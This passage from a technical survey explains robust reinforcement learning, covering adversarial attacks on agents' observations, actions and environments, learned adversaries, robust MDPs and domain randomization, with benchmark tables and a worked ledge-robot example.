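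The upper-bound version can also certify an action by proving that no perturbation within ε would change it. It certified every action in the Pong test runs but only about 48% in RoadRunner, another Atari game. Certifying a total score is harder because a changed action leads to different later states. Work on such guarantees continues, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

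### Training against a learned adversary

Stable actions do not help if the policy has no margin for error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent on a grid containing a goal and some traps. The agent stores its policy in an exact table, so there is no neural network to fool, but an adversary that shifts the observed position by one cell still makes the agent hit a trap repeatedly.

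When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, so memory helps. On the grid, a policy with only eight internal memory states almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), applies both ideas to larger tasks:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the false observations.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary, paying it the negative of the agent's reward.
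3. Repeat.

The adversary is a second neural network that learns from the results of its own perturbations, so it needs no access to the agent's internals. It was also stronger than earlier attacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack cut a standard agent's score from 5,687 to 268, while the learned adversary made the agent walk backwards and score −872.

The table gives each agent's clean score and its lowest score under six kinds of attack. PPO is the standard learning algorithm that all the agents used.

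| Task (ε) | Standard PPO | Regularizer only | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

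Combining the two defences worked best under attack on all four tasks, which suggests that they address different weaknesses. A standard agent with memory still scored −513 on Ant, so memory alone was not enough. The regularizer mattered most on Ant, whose observation contains 111 numbers. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports the same pattern for another learned-adversary method, where regularization had little effect on Hopper and Walker but a large effect on Ant.

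The table also shows a drawback that was mostly hidden in the 2020 results. The regularizer alone halved the clean score on HalfCheetah. A policy that always sent the same commands would incur no penalty, so too much weight on stability makes an agent unresponsive. At the heaviest weight tested on Hopper, the clean score fell to 1,436.

### Stronger attacks and the cost in clean performance

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured how much clean scores fall when training always uses the strongest available adversary. They fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant, even though ordinary and worst-case training have the same ideal solution under the restriction that false observations never change the best action.

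They attribute this to how training improves a policy, through many small changes that each have to raise the score. A strong adversary lowers the scores of all the fragile policies that lie between a poor robust policy and a good one, so learning stops at the poor one. In a world with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which overly strong attacks can make a task unsolvable and weak ones teach little robustness.

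Li, Lv and colleagues' remedy, BAR-PPO, mixes ordinary training with training against an adversary that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible instead of minimizing the agent's return. The table gives their results on Ant at ε = 0.15.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary throughout | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,648 |
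| 2020 regularizer | 5,367 | 5,217 | 2,355 |
| BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 4,979 | 2,825 |

The agent trained against the strongest adversary loses less than 4% of its score under attack, while BAR-PPO loses 44% but still scores far higher. Percentage loss alone is therefore a poor way to compare defences.

Newer attacks have also lowered the scores of older defences. In the same study, a regularized agent on Walker2d scored 2,775 points under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper and 997 under PA-AD, a 2022 attack that learns which direction of change does the most damage. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the evaluation protocol.

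All these attacks stay within a small ε. Sun and colleagues dropped that limit and required only that the false images look realistic. They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to predict the next frame of a game from earlier frames and actions. During an attack, they steer the model towards images that make the agent choose a bad action for the true state. One version erases objects such as pedestrians. The other generates a consistent false sequence, such as one where the car has already passed the crosswalk.

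The attack defeated every defence tested. In Pong, an agent trained with the 2020 regularizer scored −21, the minimum, and only −20.8 even when the attacker altered just a quarter of the frames. In the driving simulator, such an agent scored 5.4 or lower under attack, while an ordinary agent scored 40.3 without one. The method that Li, Zhang and colleagues derived from their theory scored below 1 in the same simulator. In Freeway, a defence that cleans up images with its own diffusion model kept at least 28.5 of about 34 points under pixel-noise attacks, but only 10.6 under the invented sequences.

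The Pong certificates cover only changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, so these results are consistent with them, but they show that such a B(s) leaves out some of the most harmful images. The attacker in these tests was unusually powerful, with access to the policy, the defences and the true state in real time. A check against earlier frames might detect an erased pedestrian, who vanishes abruptly, and a single true image exposes an invented sequence. An independent sensor may therefore help more than smoothing the policy further.

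### Changing the true state

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied changes to the environment itself, which the agent observes correctly. They used Overcooked, a game in which two characters put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. The counters normally start empty. Before a run began, an attacker could make up to three changes, each of which put an onion or a dish on a reachable counter or put onions in an empty pot. Every altered kitchen could also occur in normal play.

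The training goal is again to maximize the worst-case return, but the worst case is now over starting states that the agent really faces, each at most three changes away from the normal one.

Running the agent in every possible kitchen would take too long, so the attack estimates how much damage each change would do. It records normal runs and calculates how much each added object would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. It then discards changes that often occur in normal play and combines the most damaging of the rest.

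The changes looked harmless but had large effects. Over the six kitchen layouts, ordinary agents averaged 374 points in the normal kitchen and 46 after random changes. Some agents scored close to zero under attack, which is too little reward for reinforcement learning to build on. Wang and Liu's defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), therefore has two stages:

1. Supervised learning teaches the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. The targets are deliberately soft, so that the agent does not learn to ignore the new objects.
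2. Reinforcement learning continues from there on a mixture of normal, randomly altered and attacked kitchens.

The table shows their average scores over the six layouts. One network controlled both characters, except in the last row, where the agent had first trained with a varied group of partners.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
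| RADIAL, a defence against false observations | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| BAT after training with varied partners | 454 | 293 | 194 |

RADIAL lowered the clean score by a third and gave little protection. It had trained against changes of at most 1/255 in each input, a limit that suits faint noise but is too small for a new object on a counter. BAT improved the score even in the normal kitchen. This differs from the result with the walking robots, plausibly because the observations here were true, so the agent could learn a good response to each new kitchen without becoming less responsive. However, the test changes belonged to the same three categories as those in training, so the scores are little evidence of how the agent would handle a blocked aisle or a missing pot.

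In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for teams of agents. They call performance during a disturbance "robustness" and recovery from the state it leaves behind "resilience". In their case studies, some policies recovered well from disturbed states but failed under constant noise, and others did the reverse. Across 82,620 experiments on tasks such as drone swarms and power grids, neither quality carried over reliably from one type of perturbation to another.

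### Random noise or an adversary

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial noise of the same size. On the Ant task, random noise lowered the standard agent's score by 1%, while the worst attack made the score negative. Random errors rarely all point in the most harmful direction, and they partly cancel out over time.

Suppose the delivery robot tracks its position by adding up measured steps, each of which can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, the robot's position estimate is typically off by about 6 millimetres after 100 steps. An adversary that makes every error as large as possible in the same direction can put the estimate off by 100 millimetres, which could cause the robot to drive off a ledge.

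Random noise is the right model for errors that do not depend on the policy, such as ordinary measurement error, provided they are also independent from one step to the next. The error from a badly calibrated sensor is not adversarial, but it points the same way on every step. A designer can model this by drawing one random error for each run and keeping it fixed throughout.

An adversary is the right model when someone could tamper with the observations, or when a failure would be so serious that the designer needs to know the worst case. It is also useful for finding weaknesses before deployment. However, training against an adversary does not guarantee good behaviour under ordinary noise. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one driving policy built to resist attacks still changed some of its actions under random noise, enough to make a ride unpleasant. In *Multi-agent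 Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a smoothed policy did slightly worse without noise and slightly better with it.

Whether robust training raises the average score also depends on how often attacks occur. The Ant results imply that training against the strongest adversary beats standard PPO on this measure only if attacks affect more than about 44% of runs. The threshold is about 6% for BAR-PPO and below 1% for the 2020 regularizer, which barely lowered the clean score in that test.

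## Perturbing what the agent can do

A robot can observe its position on the ledge perfectly and still fall, because its wheels may not do what the policy commanded. The next observation is still accurate, so the agent can often correct the error one step later if it survives. In the table, a is the action the policy chose.

| Change | What the environment executes | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
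| Replacement | With probability α, a different action ā | Someone shoves the robot sideways |
| Noise | a + δ, where δ is at most ε in size | The wheels turn slightly too far |
| Delay | The command from d steps earlier | Commands travel over a slow wireless network |
| Altered action set | Some actions stop working, or new ones appear | A motor dies, or a lift opens |

New options can also be harmful, like the decoy tools that designers show to language-model agents.

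### Sharing control with an adversary

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two criteria for robustness to action errors. Both set the agent's policy π against an adversary's policy π̄ and have the same objective:

max over π of min over π̄ of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

They differ in how the two policies combine. If the agent chooses b and the adversary chooses b̄, the environment executes

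- probabilistic version: b with probability 1 − α, and b̄ with probability α;
- noisy version: (1 − α)b + αb̄ on every step.

Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

Suppose the probabilistic version is applied to the ledge example with α = 0.1. On the ledge, the adversary's worst action is to drive over the edge, so each step has a 10% chance of a fall and the route is worth 2.4, as it was on the wet floor. The safe route has no edge, so the adversary can only waste steps there by making the robot stand still. Nine steps in ten make progress, so the robot needs 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7 steps on average and earns 10 − 6.7 ≈ 3.3, which makes the safe route better. If the adversary could also make the robot reverse, the safe route would still be worth about 2.7.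 The two routes tie at an α of about 8%, slightly above the 7% slip probability found earlier, because this adversary also slows the robot on the safe route.

The noisy version can lead to a different choice. Suppose the adversary disturbs only the steering, which runs from −1 (hard towards the drop) to +1 (hard towards a wall on the other side). If the robot always steers at +1/9, the executed command is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1b̄ = 0.1 + 0.1b̄, which lies between 0 and 0.2 whatever the adversary does, so the robot never turns towards the drop. If brushing the wall carries no penalty, the ledge keeps its full value of 8. An agent can compensate for a small, steady disturbance in this way, but not for a rare action that replaces its own.

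The two versions also differ in whether the best policy can be deterministic. In the probabilistic version, some best policy is always deterministic, because only one player's action takes effect on each step and so the agent's best action does not depend on what the adversary picks at that moment. In the noisy version, the agent may need to randomize. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state world in which actions run from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, an agent that always plays 1 meets an adversary that plays −1, and earns 0.8² = 0.64. An agent that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 earns at least 0.9² = 0.81 on average, because the adversary does not know which action it will have to counter.

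### The training loop and its results

For robots with continuous motor commands, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, a learning algorithm with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows action a in state s. They added the adversary as a third network:

1. In each state, the actor and the adversary both propose an action. The program combines them by one of the two rules, adds some noise for exploration and executes the result.
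2. The program stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
3. The critic learns from stored steps. In the probabilistic version its target is r + γ[(1 − α)Q(s′, actor's action) + αQ(s′, adversary's action)].
4. The actor changes its actions to raise the critic's estimate.
5. After N rounds of steps 3 and 4, the adversary makes one update to lower the estimate.

They proved that a related procedure for the probabilistic version converges to the best worst-case value in worlds small enough to solve exactly. The proof does not cover neural networks, and they describe the practical method as a heuristic.

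They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 with five training runs per configuration. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. They then used α = 0.1 on other simulated robots without retuning. They tested each robot by changing its mass or replacing some of its actions with random ones. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most tasks, even when nothing disturbed the robot. The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and a strong adversary can make the task impossible.

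The gains in tests without perturbation are surprising, since the adversary interferes with some of the agent's practice. Tessler and colleagues interpret them as regularization, meaning that the disturbance stops the policy from relying on overly precise actions. Exploration is another likely cause. The probabilistic version beat the baseline even with no exploration noise of its own, but it lost its advantage when the researchers excluded the adversary's actions from the practice data. The noisy version kept most of its gain in that test, so its training objective seems to matter more than exploration.

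Later results suggest that the gain in normal performance depends on the learning algorithm. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) added the noisy version to SAC, a newer algorithm that already rewards varied actions, and normal performance fell.

Training a separate adversary also takes extra practice. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a second critic that estimates the worst-case return directly. Its target is r + γ × min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ), where no component of δ exceeds ε, and a few gradient steps find the most harmful δ. The policy is trained to score well with both this critic and an ordinary one. When the two critics lead to conflicting changes to the network, the program removes from each change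 the part that opposes the other, because such conflicts can slow training and greatly reduce performance.

### Forces on the body

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that pushes the robot's body. Their method, RARL, alternates between training the agent and training the adversary, as ATLA later did with an adversary that falsifies observations. The designer chooses the points where the adversary pushes, such as Hopper's foot or both feet of the two-legged Walker2d.

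Applying a force is a different intervention because the motors still carry out the agent's command in full, and the force moves the body in addition. When Hopper is in the air, its joints cannot push its body sideways because it has nothing to push against. The trained adversary pushed it horizontally at exactly those moments. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the foot's grip. An adversary limited to Hopper's three joints could do neither. A force therefore changes the transition function, and applying it requires control of the simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that Tessler and colleagues' noisy version needs no such access.

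Pinto and colleagues argue that many errors in a simulator act like missing forces. Extra friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. In their tests, policies trained against pushes outperformed ordinary ones under most combinations of changed mass and friction, although training had used only the standard values. This is better evidence of robustness than a test against the adversary that applied the pushes in training would be.

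"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also reports gains without any disturbance, but they were uneven. The best RARL policy scored higher than the best baseline policy on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and about the same on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). The average over 50 training runs improved on all four tasks, so RARL probably helped partly because fewer runs ended in a bad policy.

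### Adjusting the strength during training

All these methods need a setting for the adversary's strength, and a poor choice harms the trained policy. Liu, Kuang and Wang compared the noisy version at α = 0.01 and α = 0.2. The weak adversary left normal performance intact, while the strong one clearly lowered it on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On most tasks, however, policies trained against the strong adversary lost less performance when the robot's mass changed.

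The A2P method starts with a strength of ε = 0.1 and adjusts it during training. It measures the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a running average of earlier distances. By the published formula, ε rises when the two actions are closer than usual and falls when they are further apart, although the paper's verbal explanation describes the reverse. The formula limits how far the adversary can pull the agent from its chosen action, but distance is a crude measure of harm, since a small change in steering on a ledge can be fatal while a large change in speed may not matter.

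The researchers tested policies on four simulated robots in 121 combinations of mass and friction. On all four, A2P did better overall than plain SAC and a fixed-strength adversary, and its performance stayed close to plain SAC's in normal conditions. It also beat a version that drew the adversary's strength at random.

One of the paper's own checks raises doubts about why the method works. The parameter β sets how much weight the running average gives to the past. At β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of 0, so by the published formula ε can only fall, until the adversary has no influence. Yet on Hopper this setting scored 2,972 in normal conditions and 2,566 under an attack on the observations, close to the 3,043 and 2,621 at the recommended β = 0.5. The differences are well within the spread between runs. A brief early disturbance may therefore have been enough on that test,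 which did not vary mass or friction.

### Delayed actions

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres during a 0.1-second delay, so a correct command can arrive too late to keep it on a ledge. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) adds up the delays from sending the observation, computing the action and delivering it to the motors.

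A constant delay of h steps is fairly easy to model. The designer adds the h pending commands to the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. Random delays are harder because the agent does not know which of its earlier commands have arrived, so it cannot tell what the robot will do before the next one takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) converts the random delay into a constant one, so that existing methods apply. A common way to do this is to hold every command until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the robot slow to react even when the network is fast.

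Wikman and colleagues instead have the agent send a grid of commands. If a message can take one to three steps to arrive, the grid has three rows, one for each possible delay. A small program on the robot checks how long the message took and executes the first command in the matching row. The rest of the row holds commands for the following steps, in case no newer message arrives. The agent's algorithm, ACDA, chooses each command by predicting the state in which it would take effect, assuming that recent messages took equally long to arrive.

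The researchers recorded delays on a university library's WiFi network and replayed them in simulated robot tasks. They also added 5% noise to the actions, because in a fully predictable world an agent could in principle calculate the effect of any delay exactly. The table shows each method's best average return during training.

| Task | SAC, no special treatment | Best method assuming the longest delay | ACDA |
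|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 1,008 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
| Walker2d | 514 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

Training with the delays, as SAC did, was not enough alone. The middle column shows how much performance suffered from preparing for the longest delay on every step. When the constant-delay methods assumed shorter delays, ACDA's lead shrank, and it came first in 15 of 25 comparisons. ACDA relies on delays that change gradually, as they did on the WiFi network.

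The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) also describes training one policy over a range of delays, which treats delay as another uncertain feature of the environment.

### Weak and dead motors

A failing motor changes which actions are available, and the change usually lasts. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint a health value h between 0 and 1 and executes h × a instead of the commanded action a. A joint with h = 0.5 produces half the commanded effort, and one with h = 0 produces none. A second network estimates every joint's health by comparing the last ten commands with the movements that followed, and the policy receives these estimates. The true health values are known in simulation, so they can serve as training targets for this network.

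| Task with damaged joints | Trained undamaged | Trained with damage | Trained with damage and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Exposure to damage brought little benefit by itself. A policy without information about which joint is weak has to use one way of moving that suits every kind of damage. The policies in the middle column also lacked the ten-step history, so memory alone might explain part of the gain. But a variant that estimated a single health value for the whole robot reached only 82% of the full method's performance, so identifying the weak joint does seem to help. All the tests were in simulation, with the same kind of weakening as in training.

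In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. In each simulated run, one random joint lost power at a random moment. At the start of training, the joint kept 25% of its torque. Each time the robot followed its speed commands well enough despite the fault, the program lowered that joint's share by 1.25 percentage points, so a joint lost all its torque only after at least 20 successes.

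The policy receives no fault signal, so it has to infer the fault from its last few observations. Adding just one earlier observation gave most of the improvement. The researchers also gave the policy an extra action that sets how fast the robot steps, since a heavy robot cannot recover through quick corrections. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power, but the paper gives no success rate for the physical tests.

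Some failures force a robot to move in a completely different way. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the loss of both hind legs, after which the robot has to drag its body. The paper compares separate expert policies for each failure with a single policy for all of them. *FT-WBC* (2026) extends random faults and fault estimation to a legged robot with an arm.

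### When an action perturbation is a change of transition function

Suppose the executed action ã depends only on the current state and the chosen action, with probabilities A(ã | s, a). The designer can then leave the actions alone and change the transition function to

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over ã of A(ã | s, a) T(s′ | s, ã),

averaging the rewards in the same way. The agent faces exactly the same problem. Tessler and colleagues use this to show that their probabilistic version is a special case of worst-case training over an uncertainty set of transition functions and rewards. The designer sets only α, and never has to list possible masses or frictions.

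Expressing a perturbation as a change in the transition function T takes more care when its effect depends on past events. For a delay, the state must include commands that have been sent but not yet executed. For a worn motor, it must include the motor's health, which the agent cannot observe directly. An entirely new action cannot be expressed as a change in T, because the old T has no entry for it and the policy network has no output for it.

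The equivalence also hides how much the uncertainty set depends on the robot's own controls. The adversary on the ledge was dangerous only because "drive over the edge" was a possible command. If the robot's only commands were "forward" and "wait", the same adversary could only waste steps, and the ledge would be worth 10 − 2/0.9 ≈ 7.8. Training would then favour the ledge, even though the ledge would still be worth only 2.4 on a floor with a 10% slip probability. Action perturbations can therefore miss a danger completely if none of the agent's actions leads to it.

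Averaging can also hide how long a fault lasts. Suppose the drive motor is dead in half the runs. A transition function that averages over all runs makes each step fail with probability one half, so the robot on the safe route needs 12 steps on average and earns −2. In reality, it earns 4 in half the runs and never arrives in the others. A policy trained on the averaged version would learn to keep trying, even though a robot whose wheels have not moved for ten steps should call for help.

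## Perturbing the rules of the world

A wet floor can send a robot over an edge even if "drive over the edge" isn't one of its commands. Designers can prepare an agent for such dangers by changing the transition function, then training for the worst case, as in a robust MDP, or for the average case, as in domain randomization.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function T with a set of possible transition functions, called an uncertainty set. Researchers picture an opponent, "nature", who knows the agent's policy and picks the most harmful function in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces the idea to Satia and Lave (1973). The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

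The theory depends on an assumption called rectangularity. In its usual form, nature chooses the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, whatever it chooses elsewhere. Iyengar proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs then carry over. In particular, the best worst-case value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

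where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probabilities that nature may choose for action a in state s. Suppose that nature can pick any slip probability from 0 to 0.1 on each step of the ledge. With γ = 1, a computer can work backwards from the goal:

1. From the middle of the ledge, the robot pays 1 and then either reaches the goal (+10) or falls (−20). This is worth 9 − 30p, which is lowest at p = 0.1, where it equals 6.
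2. From the start of the ledge, the robot pays 1 and then either reaches the middle, now worth 6, or falls. This is worth 5 − 26p, which is lowest at p = 0.1, where it equals 2.4.
3. The safe route is worth 4, so the robot takes it.

If the agent can return to earlier states, the computer instead repeats the update until the values settle. When γ is below 1, the error shrinks every round, as in the calculation for false observations. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that no update with this property exists for non-rectangular sets.

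Without rectangularity, just evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* with an agent that has no choices. The agent moves around a map and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. Nature tries to keep it away for as long as possible, but the probabilities of entering each location must add up to 1. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other location once before returning. Calculating the worst case therefore shows whether the map allows such a tour, which is a well-known hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

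Rectangular problems also take a lot of computation when there are many states, because the computer has to find a minimum for every state and action. For some uncertainty sets, a penalty on the ordinary value gives the same answer. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, extend this method to robots by letting physical parameters such as friction vary instead of the probabilities. Their method allows more variation in the parameters that affect the agent's value most. They warn that the policy can become overcautious if the set is too large and risky if it is too small.

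### When independent worst cases are too cautious

Rectangularity can also make a policy overcautious by adding combinations that never occur. Suppose a leaking pipe wets exactly one of the ledge's two steps, and the robot does not know which. The slip probability is 0.1 on the wet step and 0 on the dry one.

| Wet part of the ledge | Can it happen? | Value of the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | Yes | 5.1 |
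| Second step only | Yes | 5.0 |
| Both steps | No | 2.4 |

The ledge is worth at least 5 in both possible cases, so the robot should take it. But a rectangular set that allows either step to be wet must also allow both to be wet. The robust policy therefore takes the safe route and always earns at least 1 point less than it would on the ledge.

Researchers have proposed weaker assumptions. In an s-rectangular set, nature still treats each state separately but chooses the probabilities for all the actions in that state together. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that these sets keep many of the convenient properties. An s-rectangular set would not help with the leaking pipe, which links two different states. An r-rectangular set instead builds all the transitions from a small number of shared factors. *Revisiting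 Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that neither type includes the other.

Independent choices can also hide the benefit of learning during a run. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent does not know which is which. With γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a worst-case return of 24.9. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see which state follows and choose the rewarded action from then on, for a return of 49.3. If nature could choose the result of each action separately, it would make both lead to the state with reward 0, and every policy would have a return of 0.

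### Domain randomization

Domain randomization began with images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the detector like another variation.

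Random textures change only the observations. In 2018, Peng and colleagues applied the same idea to the physics of simulated robots. OpenAI randomized both physics and appearance that year to train a robot hand, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as a slip probability between 0 and 0.1. At the start of each run, the program draws a value from every range and keeps it fixed until the run ends.

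For a fixed slip probability p, the ledge is worth 8 − 59p + 30p². If p is uniform between 0 and 0.1, p averages 0.05 and p² averages 0.01/3, so the ledge is worth 8 − 2.95 + 0.10 = 5.15 on average.

| Measure, for p between 0 and 0.1 | Ledge | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.15 | 4 |
| Return on the worst floor | 2.4 | 4 |
| Largest loss from not knowing the floor | 1.6 | 4 |

Domain randomization therefore favours the ledge, while the robust MDP favours the safe route. The last row shows how many points each route loses relative to the better route for the actual floor. A robot that always takes the ledge loses at most 1.6 points, on the wettest floor, while one that always takes the safe route loses 4 points on a dry floor. The worst-case objective ignores the 4-point loss because it depends only on the floor where a policy's return is lowest.

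Training with randomization also makes a policy cautious if the range is wide enough. If the slip probability is uniform between 0 and b, a policy optimized for average performance takes the safe route when b exceeds about 14%, while one optimized for the worst case takes it when b exceeds about 7%. Some later methods widen the ranges automatically as the agent improves.

### The case for randomization

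The argument that a randomized policy will work in the real world has three premises:

- The real world lies within the training range.
- A policy that does well on average over the range also does well in the real world.
- Training finds the policy with the best average.

Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is in the range and that training succeeds. They then prove limits on how far the resulting policy's score in reality can fall below the best possible score there. They call this difference the sim-to-real gap, but "shortfall" is a clearer name, because the gap defined earlier compares a policy's scores in simulation and reality.

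### From a good average to a good result

We can infer little about any one environment from an average alone, as the ledge shows. But suppose there are M equally likely simulators and some policy has a shortfall of at most C in each. The randomized policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its M shortfalls add up to at most MC. None can be negative, so the shortfall in the real world is at most MC.

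In the ledge example, the floor is equally likely to be dry (p = 0) or wet (p = 0.1). A robot that takes the ledge with a probability of about 71% has an expected shortfall of about 1.14 on both floors. The randomized policy's shortfall can therefore be at most twice that, or about 2.29. The randomized policy always takes the ledge, so its actual shortfall is 0 on the dry floor and 1.6 on the wet one.

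For a continuous range, the limit is C divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, plus a small error term. If one draw in 100 resembles the real world, the limit is about 100 times C. Very wide ranges therefore weaken the guarantee, even though they are more likely to include reality.

The proof also needs a policy whose C is small. When the simulators are clearly distinct, Chen and colleagues construct such a policy. It tries the actions whose results best distinguish the simulators, rules out those that do not fit the results, then follows the best policy for the remaining one. This requires memory, as in Grand-Clément's example. The trained policy need not work this way, but it must do at least as well on average.

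If the simulators may be hard to tell apart, the shortfall over a run of H steps is at most a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

Here D is an upper limit on the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. Since H is under a square root, the average loss per step approaches 0 as runs get longer. When the simulators are clearly distinct, the total loss grows only as a power of log H. However, for every policy there is some set of M simulators where the total loss is at least on the order of √(DMH).

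The bound explains why randomization can work, but it is too loose to guarantee that a robot will perform well. Suppose that M = 10, D = 10 and the unknown constant is 1. An agent that earns at most 1 point per step cannot lose more than H points in a run of H steps, so the bound is informative only when it is below H. This requires a run of about 1.7 million steps.

The condition on D also excludes the ledge, because a robot that falls off cannot return. The robot may have to fall to find out how slippery the floor is. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, in which case the loss per step never disappears. Their theory suits tasks where mistakes can be undone, such as positioning a robot arm, better than tasks where one mistake ends the run.

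### Whether training finds the best policy

In practice, nobody knows whether a trained neural network has the best possible average performance. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a much simpler problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and the penalties are quadratic. The paper proves that repeated small adjustments reach the controller with the best average performance over a finite sample of systems.

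The proof requires the systems to be very similar. Each is described by a matrix, and any two matrices can differ by at most two millionths divided by two factors that are each at least 1. The first controller must also keep every sampled system stable. A second procedure can find such a controller by gradually changing the discount factor.

The limit comes from the proof method, and training may well succeed with much larger differences. Still, the result shows how little theory supports this premise. Realistic ranges of friction and mass are far wider than the proof covers, and a neural network with memory is much harder to analyse than a linear controller. Fujinami and colleagues report that engineers rely on complicated schedules of training settings to make randomization work.

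### Fitting the range to real data

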